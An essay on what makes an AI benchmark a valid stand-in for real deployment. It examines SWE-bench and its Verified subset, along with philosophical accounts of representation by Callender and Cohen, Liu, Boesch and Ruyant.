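# What makes an AI benchmark a valid representation of the deployment contexts it is used to predict

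## What it means for a benchmark to stand for real use

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The tasks might be exam questions, photographs to label or faults in a computer program to repair. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the system gets right. People then use that score to judge how the system will do in a deployment context, such as a clinic or a software company. A deployment context consists of the users, tasks, tools, stakes and surroundings in which people actually use the system.

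*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the usual reason for using a benchmark score to predict how a system will perform in deployment. Nobody can test a system on every possible input or under every condition of use, so a benchmark serves as a proxy for real-world performance through "a sufficiently representative set of examples". Much of this argument depends on the word "representative", which has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

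### The parts of a benchmark, and how its use widened

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a task, which specifies what the system has to predict; a standard dataset, split into training and evaluation portions; a metric, which turns the system's answers into a score; and a public leaderboard, which ranks systems by score. Its example is MNIST, a benchmark from 1998. The task is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is the share of evaluation images identified correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers consider the benchmark solved.

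Benchmark scores were originally meant only to compare methods on a particular problem. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was one of the main funders of early AI research, and the researchers it paid kept promising translation or object recognition within months or a few years. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. After the disappointments and the funding cuts that followed, DARPA needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what is now called the Common Task Framework, which meant choosing a concrete problem, publishing data for building models, and judging every entry on data its builders had not seen. If one technique beat another on the unseen data, it was the better technique for that problem, and the comparison required no broader claim.

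Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) describes how evaluators now use benchmarks to make much broader claims than they once did. Good results on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, used to count as evidence about training methods, because methods that did well there also tended to produce better models for other tasks. Today evaluators rate the models themselves and treat the score as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often with little evidence that the proxy is valid. It is harder to validate for general-purpose models, because their developers have no single task in mind. They therefore test for an abstract ability, such as "reasoning", and assume that it will help everywhere.

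According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations use them to judge whether it can automate particular jobs. NIST, the US standards agency, also wants good benchmarking practice to inform purchasing decisions, though its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) lists poor transfer to the real world among the standard complaints against benchmarks, alongside gaming and narrow research goals.

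### A benchmark of bug fixes

The running example is a coding benchmark. Programmers keep and share code on the website GitHub, where each project has a list of "issues", which are reports of faults or requests for features. To resolve an issue, someone submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this routine into a benchmark in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests, the small programs that check whether the code does what it should. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which the software installed and ran without errors and at least one test went from failing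 to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, an AI system receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce an edit without seeing the tests. A program applies the edit, then runs the tests that a correct fix should make pass and the tests that already passed and should still pass. An issue counts as resolved only if all of these tests pass, and the system's score is the percentage of issues it resolves. The best system in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

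Some SWE-bench tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one whose test required the exact wording of a warning message that was not in the issue. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people labelling each one. The screening removed 68.3% of them, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% in the original SWE-bench.

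OpenAI said its motive was safety. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking catastrophic risks, had a risk category for models that can act autonomously, and the ability to complete software tasks alone was a key component of that category's "Medium" level. So the same 500 bug fixes stood for both ordinary programming work and a step towards dangerous autonomy.

By early 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not reliably solve. Reviewers found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory, which means they had been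 trained on them. The benchmark is therefore out of date as a measure of the best systems, but it remains a good example because so many people have examined it.

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), where "PRs" are pull requests, the evaluation group METR asks whether a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified means that a model can resolve 60% of real open-source issues. In that reading, the benchmark's target, the part of the world it is about, is useful work on live software projects. Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) describes most of the visible differences between the benchmark and this target, and METR adds the ones that concern review.

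| | SWE-bench Verified | A live software project |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | 87% bug fixes; an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks within an hour | Also design, new features and restructuring of old code |
| The request | A clear written issue that has survived screening | Often vague, with much left to the engineer's judgement |
| The code | 12 public Python projects; one of them, Django, supplies nearly half the tasks | Often private code that the model has never met |
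| Age | A fixed set; half the issues date from 2020 or earlier | Current |
| The judge | Automated tests | A maintainer, who also cares about style and the project's standards |
| Attempts | One submission without feedback | Several rounds of comment and revision |

A list of differences like this does not settle much by itself, since a street map differs from a city in nearly every respect and people can still use it to find the station. Some of the differences may also be less serious than they look. Other researchers had complained that certain issue texts in SWE-bench suggest the solution, which would make the tasks too easy. Brand and Denain argue that this makes the benchmark more like real use, because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. They worry more that the benchmark uses familiar code, since a model that has seen Django many times in training may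 do worse on a company's private software.

### Representative of a population, representation of a target

In the statistical sense, a sample is representative of a population when results on the sample are a fair estimate of results on the whole. This is a relation between a part and the larger set it came from, and there is well-developed mathematics for it. For a model $f$ and a set $D_e$ of evaluation examples, Freiesleben and Zezulka write the average error on the benchmark as

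$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i, y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer $f(x_i)$ is from the correct answer $y_i$. The quantity of interest is the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the average over the whole population. The first number is a good estimate of the second if the evaluation data played no part in building the model, if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, at the price of wider error margins.

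NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of the agency's guidance, also distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because chance partly determined which questions were included, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

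SWE-bench Verified does poorly by these standards. Models had seen some of the answers in training, which breaks the first condition. OpenAI also didn't draw the 500 tasks purely at random. It kept as many of the longer ones as it could and sampled the rest. Even if all three conditions held, the population would be something like well-specified, merged pull requests with new tests in a dozen Python projects. The statistics would support conclusions about more pull requests of that kind, but they wouldn't establish whether those conclusions also apply to the work of a bank's software department.

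In the other sense, a thing represents its target by being about it. Philosophers call the thing that does the representing, such as a map, an equation or a benchmark, a "vehicle". A vehicle need not be a sample of its target, just as a street map is not a random sample of streets. The relation also runs in only one direction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), a photograph represents the cracks in an aeroplane's wing, but the wing does not represent the photograph.

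A set of cases can stand for a setting without being statistically representative of it, or be statistically representative without standing for it. A hospital could write twenty imaginary cases to stand for its night shift. The cases would not be a random sample of anything, but they could still represent the night shift, well or badly. A random hundred of last year's admissions would be statistically representative of the year, even if nobody had yet used them as a stand-in for it. When people call a benchmark "representative of real use", they may mean either thing, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

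Researchers who study neural networks use "representation" in a third sense, to mean a pattern of activity inside a network that carries information about its inputs. That sense does not apply here, because the subject is what the benchmark represents.

### Three questions about representation

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how models represent the world, given that most models are false in many details. A standard model in population genetics, for example, assumes an infinite number of rabbits. In *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, Callender and Cohen (2006) complain that philosophers have conflated several questions in this debate, and they separate three. They did not discuss AI, so the benchmark examples below extend their questions.

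The constitution question is what makes one thing a representation of another at all. What makes SWE-bench represent work on live software projects, rather than the history of Django or only its own 2,294 tasks? It could be its makers' intentions, its users' habits, or some likeness between the tasks and the work.

The normative question is what makes a representation good. For SWE-bench, assuming it does represent live software work, the question is whether a score of 60% is a reliable guide to how much of that work a system can do.

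The demarcation question is what separates scientific representations from other kinds. A company's promotional video of an AI agent fixing a bug also represents, in some way, what the agent can do at work, so we can ask whether a benchmark differs in kind from the video. Callender and Cohen doubt that anyone will find a strict criterion. We don't much need one here, because someone deciding whether to use the agent needs to know what she can learn from the video or the benchmark more than whether either counts as scientific.

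The most important distinction is between whether a benchmark represents real use at all and whether it does so accurately, because a bad representation is still a representation. Callender and Cohen illustrate this with the lantern signal from the American Revolution, one if the British come by land and two if by sea. Suppose the British come by sea and the man in the tower hangs only one lantern. The signal is false, but it misleads people because it is still a signal about the British. Similarly, "SWE-bench doesn't represent real software engineering" can mean that the benchmark has nothing to do with software engineering, which is hard to believe, or that it gives a distorted picture of it. Only the second complaint calls for evidence about how systems perform in use.

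Representations are valuable because they allow surrogate reasoning, which means studying one thing (the vehicle) to draw conclusions about another (the target). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which takes the idea from the philosopher Chris Swoyer, makes it a condition that any theory of scientific representation must meet. For example, a doctor examines an X-ray to draw conclusions about a bone. The word "cat" also stands for something, but we can't learn about cats by studying its letters.

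R. I. G. Hughes, whose account Callender and Cohen discuss, divided this kind of reasoning into three activities that apply fairly well to benchmarks. In denotation, parts of the vehicle stand for parts of the target, so each benchmark task stands for a job that a maintainer might need done. In demonstration, the user works on the vehicle to get a result, for example by running the system on the tasks and finding that it resolves 60% of them. In interpretation, the user turns that result into a claim about the target, such as that the system will resolve about 60% of the issues on a live project, which can be wrong even if the score was calculated correctly.

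There are four main views of what justifies treating a benchmark as standing for its deployment context. On the stipulation view, which is Callender and Cohen's account of what makes one thing represent another, a benchmark represents a context as soon as someone declares that it does. On the licensing view, a term from the philosopher Brandon Boesch, the activities of a scientific community must establish what the benchmark represents, and a declaration alone is not enough. On the fit view, the benchmark must match its target closely enough, for a stated purpose, that conclusions drawn from the benchmark are reliable for the target. On the validity view, which comes from psychological and educational testing, validity belongs only to a particular inference from a benchmark's scores, not to the benchmark itself.

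## The view that a declared mapping is enough

Callender and Cohen answer the constitution question by saying that one thing represents another because someone has stipulated that it does. In *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation* they apply this to every vehicle scientists use, including equations, drawings and "toothpick constructions", and they put almost no limits on what can stand for what. They have a serious argument for this view, although it sounds too easy, and they claim that a declaration achieves much less than a reader might expect.

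### From thoughts to models

The argument starts with the philosopher of language Paul Grice's account of what it is for a speaker to mean something. Roughly, a speaker means that it is raining if she says something intending to make a hearer believe that it is raining. Her words have that meaning because of her state of mind. Callender and Cohen generalise this idea and call it "General Griceanism". On this view, most representations get their power to represent from a small core of more basic ones, which are probably thoughts.

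The explanation has two stages. The first traces a derivative representation, such as a diagram, back to the thoughts of the people who make or use it. The second explains how thoughts can be about anything. Callender and Cohen regard the first stage as nearly trivial, since it only replaces a problem about diagrams with a problem about minds. The second is a deep and unsolved problem, but it belongs to the philosophy of mind, and everyone needs a solution to it anyway. This leaves philosophers of science with no special problem of their own. (If thoughts do not represent anything, as a few philosophers hold, the same strategy could start from language instead.)

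The lantern signal from the American Revolution is an example of the first stage. Paul Revere and his friend Joseph Warren presumably agreed on the code beforehand. When Warren hung two lanterns in the belfry, he could reasonably intend Revere to conclude that the British were coming by sea. Two lanterns stood for a sea crossing because the two men had agreed that they would, not because two lanterns look more like a sea crossing than one does.

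Callender and Cohen give two reasons to doubt that scientific models represent things differently from lanterns. First, scientists use models, sentences and pictures to represent the same things, which would be a surprising coincidence if each had its own unrelated way of representing them. Second, whether a model is about something shouldn't depend on whether it counts as science. Freud's model of the unconscious, for example, is about the unconscious whether or not his theory is scientific.

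Once thoughts can pass on their "aboutness" by stipulation, creating further representations takes very little effort. Callender and Cohen say that the salt shaker on the dinner table can represent Madagascar if you stipulate that it does. When your dinner partner asks for your favourite land mass, you can then answer by drawing attention to the shaker, although this works better if she knows about the stipulation. A representation can stand for a fact as well as a thing. Your left hand could represent the family cat, or the fact that the cat is on the mat.

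On this view, a salt shaker could represent a bridge just as well as a careful drawing could, but an engineer still has reason to make the drawing because it is more useful. Similarly, people use an upturned right hand to stand for Michigan because it has roughly the shape of the state, so they can point to a spot on it to show where a town lies. An upturned left hand could represent Michigan too, but it would normally be foolish to use one. The right hand represents Michigan only because people stipulate that it does, and its shape makes it a convenient and informative representation.

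### Vacuous or too demanding

According to rival accounts, a model represents its target because it is similar to it, because the two share a structure, or because users can draw inferences from one to the other. Callender and Cohen argue that every such condition is "either vacuous or too demanding". Any two things are connected by some similarity, some match of structure and some inference, so a condition that requires only some connection excludes nothing. But every attempt by philosophers to specify which connection is needed has been too narrow to cover the variety of things that scientists use as representations.

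The same dilemma arises for benchmarks. SWE-bench is similar to a live software project, since both contain Python code and bug reports. It is also similar to a history of Django, since many of its tasks come from that project, and in a thin sense to a telephone directory, since both are long lists of entries. Suppose we also require the benchmark to contain the same mix of work as its target. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of bug fixes, so it would not represent software work in general at all, even badly. That seems wrong, because people who complain about its narrow mix of tasks are complaining that it represents software work badly.

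Defenders of the similarity view could let users decide which similarities count. Callender and Cohen note that some defenders can be read this way, and they think the disagreement then becomes mostly verbal. If users settle case by case what counts as similar, their stipulation establishes the representation and similarity adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes much the same criticism of a version of the view that includes the user's purposes. It argues that the user's intentions mainly explain why something represents its target, while similarity describes only a style of representation or a standard of accuracy.

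One half of the dilemma, that any two things are similar in some respect, is hard to deny. The other half, that every specific condition is too narrow, is weaker because it rests on past failures and on the assumption that one account has to cover everything from toothpick bridges to quantum mechanics. Someone interested only in benchmarks could settle for a condition that covers only benchmarks. She would still have trouble with misrepresentation, though. If a benchmark had to match its target in the respects that matter in order to represent it, then a benchmark that failed to match would not represent the target at all, even badly.

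### Being a representation and being a good one

Some philosophers find it absurd that anything could serve as a scientific model. Steven French insists that the right relationships between model and system must be in place, and Daniela Bailer-Jones worries that a model set up by decree might not be about the world in any informative way. Callender and Cohen suspect that both are confusing what makes something a representation with what makes it a good one. They suggest the critics have noticed that nobody with ordinary scientific purposes would choose such a model. Scientists don't use live jellyfish as models because they sting, and they don't illustrate economics papers with stock clip-art of people climbing a growth chart because it would be embarrassing. These are practical reasons, and they don't show that either object is incapable of representing something.

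Callender and Cohen call these constraints "pragmatic", but they explain in a footnote that the constraints on scientists' choice of vehicle will typically be epistemic, meaning that they concern what someone can learn by using it. This is because scientists aim to acquire knowledge. The match between a model and the world is therefore not just a matter of convenience, and likeness may matter a great deal in science, even though it isn't what makes a model a representation.

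They use the same distinction to answer the worry that their view treats good and bad science as equal. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. A model of phlogiston and a model of electrons are both models, but the electron model is better by the standards that people who believe in electrons use, such as how well it predicts and explains, and how wide a range of data it covers.

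### What the declaration does for SWE-bench

Callender and Cohen wrote about scientific models, and their view is extended to benchmarks here. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that philosophers have studied how data represent the world, but not in the context of benchmarking.

The stipulation view does fit the way AI researchers talk. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adopts a definition in which a benchmark combines test datasets with metrics, "conceptualised as representing one or more specific tasks or related capabilities". On that definition, somebody's conception of what the data stand for is part of what makes them a benchmark. (The definition adds that a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark, which is closer to the licensing view.)

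Jimenez and colleagues declared what SWE-bench represents in their paper's subtitle, *Can language models resolve real-world GitHub issues?* On the stipulation view, this declaration is enough to make the tasks represent the work of resolving issues on real software projects, even if every task were badly chosen.

OpenAI treated its 500 screened tasks as a sign of progress towards dangerous autonomy, but a bank could declare that they stand for the work of its own software department. Callender and Cohen don't need to say which declaration is true, because the same tasks can represent different things for different users. Not everyone accepts that private intentions can determine what something represents. Philosophers of language call this the "Humpty Dumpty" problem, after the Lewis Carroll character who claims to use "glory" to mean "a nice knockdown argument". Boesch objects on related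 grounds that a scientific community, rather than any one scientist, settles what a model represents.

If the declaration settles what the benchmark is about, then complaints about realism have to be complaints about usefulness. For example, SWE-bench Verified scores code with automated tests, whereas a real maintainer also cares about style. On the stipulation view, this is a reason to doubt that the score will predict which changes a maintainer would accept, but not a reason to deny that the benchmark represents software work. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* requires a benchmark to capture enough of the structure of deployment settings to predict performance reliably. Callender and Cohen could likewise accept that requirement in full, as a condition on a benchmark that people want to use for prediction.

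The same benchmark can be useful to one person and useless to another because they have different purposes. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes a familiar argument between a policy researcher, who says that benchmark scores certify almost nothing about fitness for a real setting, and a machine-learning researcher, who says that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress. Koyejo thinks both are right, because they want to use the score differently. On the stipulation view, the two researchers can agree about what the benchmark represents and still disagree about whether it is any good, if one wants to compare training methods and the other wants to decide whether a hospital should buy the system.

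The view is also right that a bad benchmark can still represent its target. We naturally say that the SWE-bench task with the unstated warning message understated a system's ability to fix bugs. When a system remembers a published fix from its training data, its score overstates how well it can fix new bugs. Neither error would be possible if the benchmark didn't represent bug-fixing ability in the first place.

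Declaring that a benchmark stands for real use provides no evidence that it does. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and a benchmark's makers can declare the mapping just as easily whether or not its scores predict anything. We might reasonably expect a benchmark made by experienced engineers to be better than one made by amateurs, but our reason would be what we know about the engineers and how they chose the tasks, which would be just as good a reason if they had declared nothing.

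Callender and Cohen end by listing the questions that their view leaves open, and one of them is close to the question about benchmarks. Physicists explain how a substance can exist in several phases, such as solid and liquid, with a mathematical result about an infinitely large lattice whose parts interact only with their nearest neighbours. Real substances are finite and their interactions are more complicated. Callender and Cohen see no difficulty in the infinite lattice representing a real substance. They think the serious question is whether the result explains or confirms anything about real substances. Likewise, they would see no difficulty in 500 Python tasks representing a bank's software department, but stipulating that the tasks represent the department isn't meant to settle whether the bank can learn anything from a score on them.

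### Liu's objection

Liu (2014), in *Re-inflating the Conception of Scientific Representation*, argues that Callender and Cohen conflate two kinds of representation. A symbol, such as a stop sign or an airline's logo, calls something to mind by convention but gives no information about what it stands for. People can use an epistemic representation, such as a map or a scientific model, to learn what its target is like. Ruyant (2021), in *True Griceanism*, explains the contrast in terms of belief. A symbol brings to mind something the audience can already think about, whereas an epistemic representation can give them new beliefs. Liu thinks the two differ in function, and that this difference can't be reduced to some vehicles being more convenient than others. An airline could replace its logo with any other shape that would do the same job, but moving a map's streets around at random would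 ruin the map.

*Symbolic versus Modelistic Elements in Scientific Modeling* (Liu, 2015) supports the distinction with an observation about language. A physics textbook might state that molecules in Boyle's model of a gas have negligible sizes. This could describe the parts of the model or the gas itself, and readers hardly notice the ambiguity. By contrast, "The Statue of Liberty is one of Americans' core values" is obviously wrong, because it confuses a symbol with what it symbolises. By this test, benchmarks are like models, not symbols. "The system fixes 60% of bugs" can mean 60% of the tasks in the benchmark or 60% of the bugs that programmers meet at work, and people easily move from one meaning to the other.

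The objection matters because benchmarks exist to support surrogate reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses Liu's complaint, pointing out that stipulating that the salt shaker represents Madagascar does not explain how to learn about Madagascar from the shaker. Even if Callender and Cohen want to treat learning as a pragmatic matter, it is reasonable to ask them how it works.

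Callender and Cohen's best reply starts from Liu's concession about a sheet of paper with lines and dots that look little like the street plan of Paris. Once someone adds the names of the Paris streets, Liu writes, it is "a very bad map perhaps, but no less a map of Paris". On Liu's account, whether one thing is a model of another depends solely on whether its symbols refer to the intended parts of the target, while how its other parts are arranged determines whether it is a good model. This is very nearly Callender and Cohen's distinction. They could accept everything Liu says about how maps inform us and treat it as part of the normative question, with the reminder that the pragmatic constraints in science are mostly epistemic.

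The reply works against anyone who says that a vehicle must succeed in informing us about its target before it can represent it, since that rule would disqualify the bad map of Paris. But Liu can appeal to function rather than success. A broken thermometer is still an instrument for measuring temperature, and a bad benchmark is still an instrument for finding out how systems perform, whereas the salt shaker was never meant for finding out anything. This difference also separates benchmarks from logos. Callender and Cohen can call it a difference in how people use things, but their account leaves it out.

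Contessa, in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, builds on a distinction from Mauricio Suárez that helps to locate the disagreement. A vehicle may simply denote its target, as a name does. It is an epistemic representation if the user interprets it in a way that allows her to draw conclusions about the target, even if some of those conclusions are false. When the conclusions are true, the representation is also faithful. A bare declaration gives us denotation, and Liu is right that we need more than denotation to learn anything. (Ruyant tries to supply the rest within a Gricean account, by requiring that the user treat the vehicle as reliable or at least pretend to.)

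Even so, stipulation can do more than the objection suggests. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest sees that the salt shaker is to the right of the pepper mill and infers that Madagascar is to the east of Mozambique, which the entry treats as going beyond stipulation. But the guests could stipulate that the pepper mill is Mozambique and that "to the right of" means "to the east of", and then draw conclusions from the table as they would from a crude map. Those conclusions would be reliable only if whoever arranged the table knew some geography. If somebody used the shaker and put it back on the other side of the mill, the guests would wrongly infer that Madagascar is to the west of Mozambique, and further stipulation would not correct the error.

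A benchmark's makers can likewise declare that its tasks stand for issues on live software projects, and that a score of 60% means the system would resolve 60% of those issues. The second declaration is useful because it turns a vague claim about "real-world" ability into a prediction that could be wrong. Liu's objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that a declaration can make a benchmark represent real use. It does show that picking out a target is only a small part of what we want from a benchmark. The makers can stipulate what a score is supposed to mean, but whether a system that resolves 60% of the tasks will resolve anything like 60% of live issues depends on the system and the projects.

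## The view that a community must license the representation

Callender and Cohen allow one person to make a model represent something by declaring that it does. That may be enough for a private association, but Boesch (2017) argues in *There Is A Special Problem of Scientific Representation* that what a scientific model represents depends on the practice in which scientists build and use it. On his view, a lone scientist can't give a model a new target by announcing one.

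### Reminders and models

Boesch starts with a relation he calls "reminiscence". One thing is reminiscent of another for a person if thinking about the first makes her think about the second, and she sees a connection between them. The smell of honeysuckle might remind someone of golf in this way. People can also create reminders on purpose. Someone might draw a symbol on her hand to remember to buy bread. Her decision is enough to create the reminder, which works because of what she thinks when she sees it. She might make the symbol look like a loaf, but only for convenience. The same is true of the salt shaker that stands for Madagascar. Boesch thinks Callender and Cohen can distinguish a scientific model from such a reminder only by what people use the model for.

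He thinks reminiscence also differs from representation in that it can be private. If two aunts disagree about whether a baby is reminiscent of its grandfather, neither is ultimately correct, but scientists can be wrong about what a model represents.

Boesch's main example is the Lotka-Volterra model, a pair of equations that ecologists use to represent how populations of predators and prey rise and fall. Suppose a rogue scientist stipulates that the model represents population change due to genetic drift, which is random change in how common different versions of a gene are. On the stipulation view, the equations now represent drift, very badly. Boesch says that they don't scientifically represent drift at all. One reason is that the scientist would learn nothing useful about drift from them. But he also objects that she is ignoring how other people developed the model and what they understand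 by it. (Scientists can still argue about how to use a model, and Boesch counts their arguments as part of the practice.)

Boesch makes the same point about art. Nobody can make Picasso's *Guernica* represent the pain of cyberbullying just by saying so. The artist's intention isn't strictly necessary for representation. When a student asked the writer Flannery O'Connor about the significance of a character's hat, she answered that it was to cover his head. Boesch thinks the hat might still stand for something, if that reading suited the character and O'Connor's wider themes as critics and readers understand them.

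### How Volterra and Lotka built their model

Boesch calls the missing element "licensing", and defines it as the activities by which scientists establish that a vehicle represents its target. Most of the activities Boesch describes are work on the model itself, although the word suggests a vote or a committee's permission.

Vito Volterra began with a puzzle about fish. During the First World War there was less fishing in the Adriatic, and predatory fish became more numerous. Volterra wrote an equation for a single species, then added other species and considered what happens when they compete for food or when one eats the other. In modern notation, the equations for the second case are

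$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \delta xy - \gamma y,$$

where $x$ is the number of prey and $y$ the number of predators. The prey breed at rate $\alpha$ and die in proportion to how often they meet predators, while the predators multiply by eating and otherwise die off at rate $\gamma$. Both populations go up and down in cycles. Over a whole cycle, the average number of prey is $\gamma/\delta$ and the average number of predators is $\alpha/\beta$.

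Suppose fishing removes both species at rate $\varepsilon$. This lowers $\alpha$ to $\alpha - \varepsilon$ and raises $\gamma$ to $\gamma + \varepsilon$, so the averages become $(\gamma + \varepsilon)/\delta$ for prey and $(\alpha - \varepsilon)/\beta$ for predators. When people fish less, $\varepsilon$ falls and the average number of predators rises, as it did in the Adriatic. Volterra wrote that the most important of his laws "seems in perfect accord with the statistical results".

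Alfred Lotka derived the model differently. He started from a very general equation for how matter moves between the parts of a system and applied it to problems in chemistry and biology. He concluded that predator and prey populations would oscillate forever, and he connected this result to the philosopher Herbert Spencer's theoretical principles, but he did not apply the model to any data. Boesch thinks Lotka licensed the model too, so licensing does not require a successful test.

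The equations above assume that prey multiply without limit when there are no predators, and that each predator's kills rise in direct proportion to the number of prey. These are idealisations, meaning simplifications that scientists know to be false. In the 1940s some ecologists moved to a version based on the ratio of predators to prey, and others dropped the assumption of direct proportion. Boesch says such changes license the model for new targets, and he includes the "awareness of and management of idealizations" in licensing.

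Boesch then imagines a history without this work, in which Lotka and Volterra drew a five-pointed star for no particular reason and stipulated that it represented predator-prey relations. Callender and Cohen would have to call the star a representation, though a terrible one. Boesch says it is not a scientific representation at all, because nobody has built anything into it that could help answer a question about predators and prey.

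So licensing includes some concern for fit. On Boesch's account, it is hard to see how ecologists could license the star by voting for it, since the star would still be just as useless for explaining the fish. But scientists can build a model in response to real observations and still be wrong about the world, and Boesch doesn't make success a condition of licensing.

The star is a less decisive example than it looks, because it lacks both a history in a scientific community and parts that anyone could reason with. A student who worked out the Lotka-Volterra equations alone and never showed them to anyone could still use them to draw conclusions about foxes and rabbits, and it seems natural to say that the equations represent those animals. If so, the star fails to represent because nobody can reason with it, which was Liu's complaint about the salt shaker, and the explanation doesn't need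 a community. Boesch could answer that the student still relies on a practice, since other people taught her calculus and the idea of a population. That is fair, but it makes licensing much easier to get than his history of the model suggests.

### What a map is of, and what someone uses it for

Ruyant thinks Boesch's objection works against Callender and Cohen but not against Grice, whose theory they borrowed. Grice distinguished what a speaker means on a particular occasion from what her words mean in general. If someone points at a butterfly and says "moth", she means the butterfly, even though the word means something else. Her meaning depends on her intentions, while the word's meaning depends on norms about how speakers of the language should use it. Callender and Cohen used only the part of Grice's theory about what speakers mean.

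Ruyant makes the same distinction for representations. Suppose someone walks around New York with a map of Mexico City, thinking it is a map of New York. She is using it to represent New York, but in general it is still a map of Mexico City, and would be even if no one ever used it. People made it for navigating Mexico City, and map users accept it for that purpose. Ruyant calls this kind of licensing "a social guarantee of optimality", meaning that the community vouches for a particular use as the right one.

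*Two senses of representation in science* (Ruyant, 2024) defines each sense. A person uses a vehicle to represent something if she applies rules to the vehicle to form beliefs about that thing, and accepts that this is a reliable way to learn about it. A kind of structure represents a kind of system in a community if its members consider it appropriate to use the structure in that way. A rogue scientist can therefore use the Lotka-Volterra equations to represent genetic drift, provided she draws conclusions about drift from them and trusts the method, but in ecology the equations still represent predators and prey. Ruyant calls the scientist's use of them "misuse", and distinguishes it from misrepresentation, in which a model is inaccurate about its own target.

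Ruyant's account settles much of the dispute. Callender and Cohen are roughly right about individual uses, and Boesch is right about what a model represents in general. The account also helps explain how new models can represent. If a model needed a history of reception and use before it could represent anything, it is unclear how anyone could introduce one. For Ruyant, Lotka could use the equations to represent predators and prey on the day he wrote them down, and they acquired their general status later.

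Boesch's own account is close to this. *The Means-End Account of Scientific, Representational Actions* (Boesch 2017) analyses what an individual scientist does when she uses a model. She interacts with something other than the target as a means to a scientific aim, and scientific practice has to license her way of pursuing it. So Boesch also recognises individual uses, but he counts them as scientific only if the practice licenses them.

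Boesch and Ruyant still disagree about whether careful construction is part of what makes a model represent its target. Boesch thinks it is part of what makes the Lotka-Volterra model represent predators and prey. Ruyant thinks the community's norm makes the model represent them, and that the model's reliability at most explains how the norm came about. A community might license a model out of habit, or because its author is famous, and an entirely unreliable map can still be a map. If ecologists invented rules for reading predator numbers off a five-pointed star, and came to consider this the proper method, Ruyant would have to say that the star represented predators and prey for them, while Boesch would presumably deny it.

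Ruyant's answer is better for thinking about benchmarks, because a research field can adopt a poor benchmark through habit or deference, and we want to be able to say that the field then has a poor benchmark rather than none. In *Communal Norms of Representation are Conceptual* (2024), Ruyant argues that communal norms settle what a model is about, which is a question of "relevance", while the model's accuracy depends on what the target is like. On this view, a licence guarantees less than Boesch's example suggests. Volterra's work on the fish data gives us some reason to trust the model, but ecologists' approval alone gives us a reason only if they approve of models for good reasons.

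### Licensing a benchmark

Neither philosopher discusses AI benchmarks in these works, so applying their views to benchmarks goes beyond what they claim. But the usual definition of a benchmark already mentions a community of researchers. *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes a version in which the community's purpose is to have "a shared framework for the comparison of methods". That purpose is very different from predicting how a system will perform in a hospital.

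Following Boesch, we should look at how people developed, received and used a benchmark. Its makers would explain why its tasks represent a particular kind of work. People who do that work would write or check the tasks, and outside reviewers would look for mistakes. The makers would also document which conclusions the scores don't support, as Hardy and colleagues recommend. Other researchers would then adopt the benchmark, find faults in it and revise it.

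SWE-bench has much of this history. It gives a reason for each step in selecting its tasks, and professional developers later screened them. Its most important idealisation is that it replaces the maintainer of a software project with a set of automated tests. METR did for SWE-bench roughly what later ecologists did for the Lotka-Volterra equations when it asked whether maintainers would merge the changes that passed these tests. Licences can also lapse, and OpenAI, which had helped to improve the benchmark, withdrew its support in 2026 when it stopped reporting scores on it.

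Adoption is the weakest evidence on this list, since a laboratory may report a score mainly because its competitors do. Whether widely accepted benchmarks are better is a separate empirical question.

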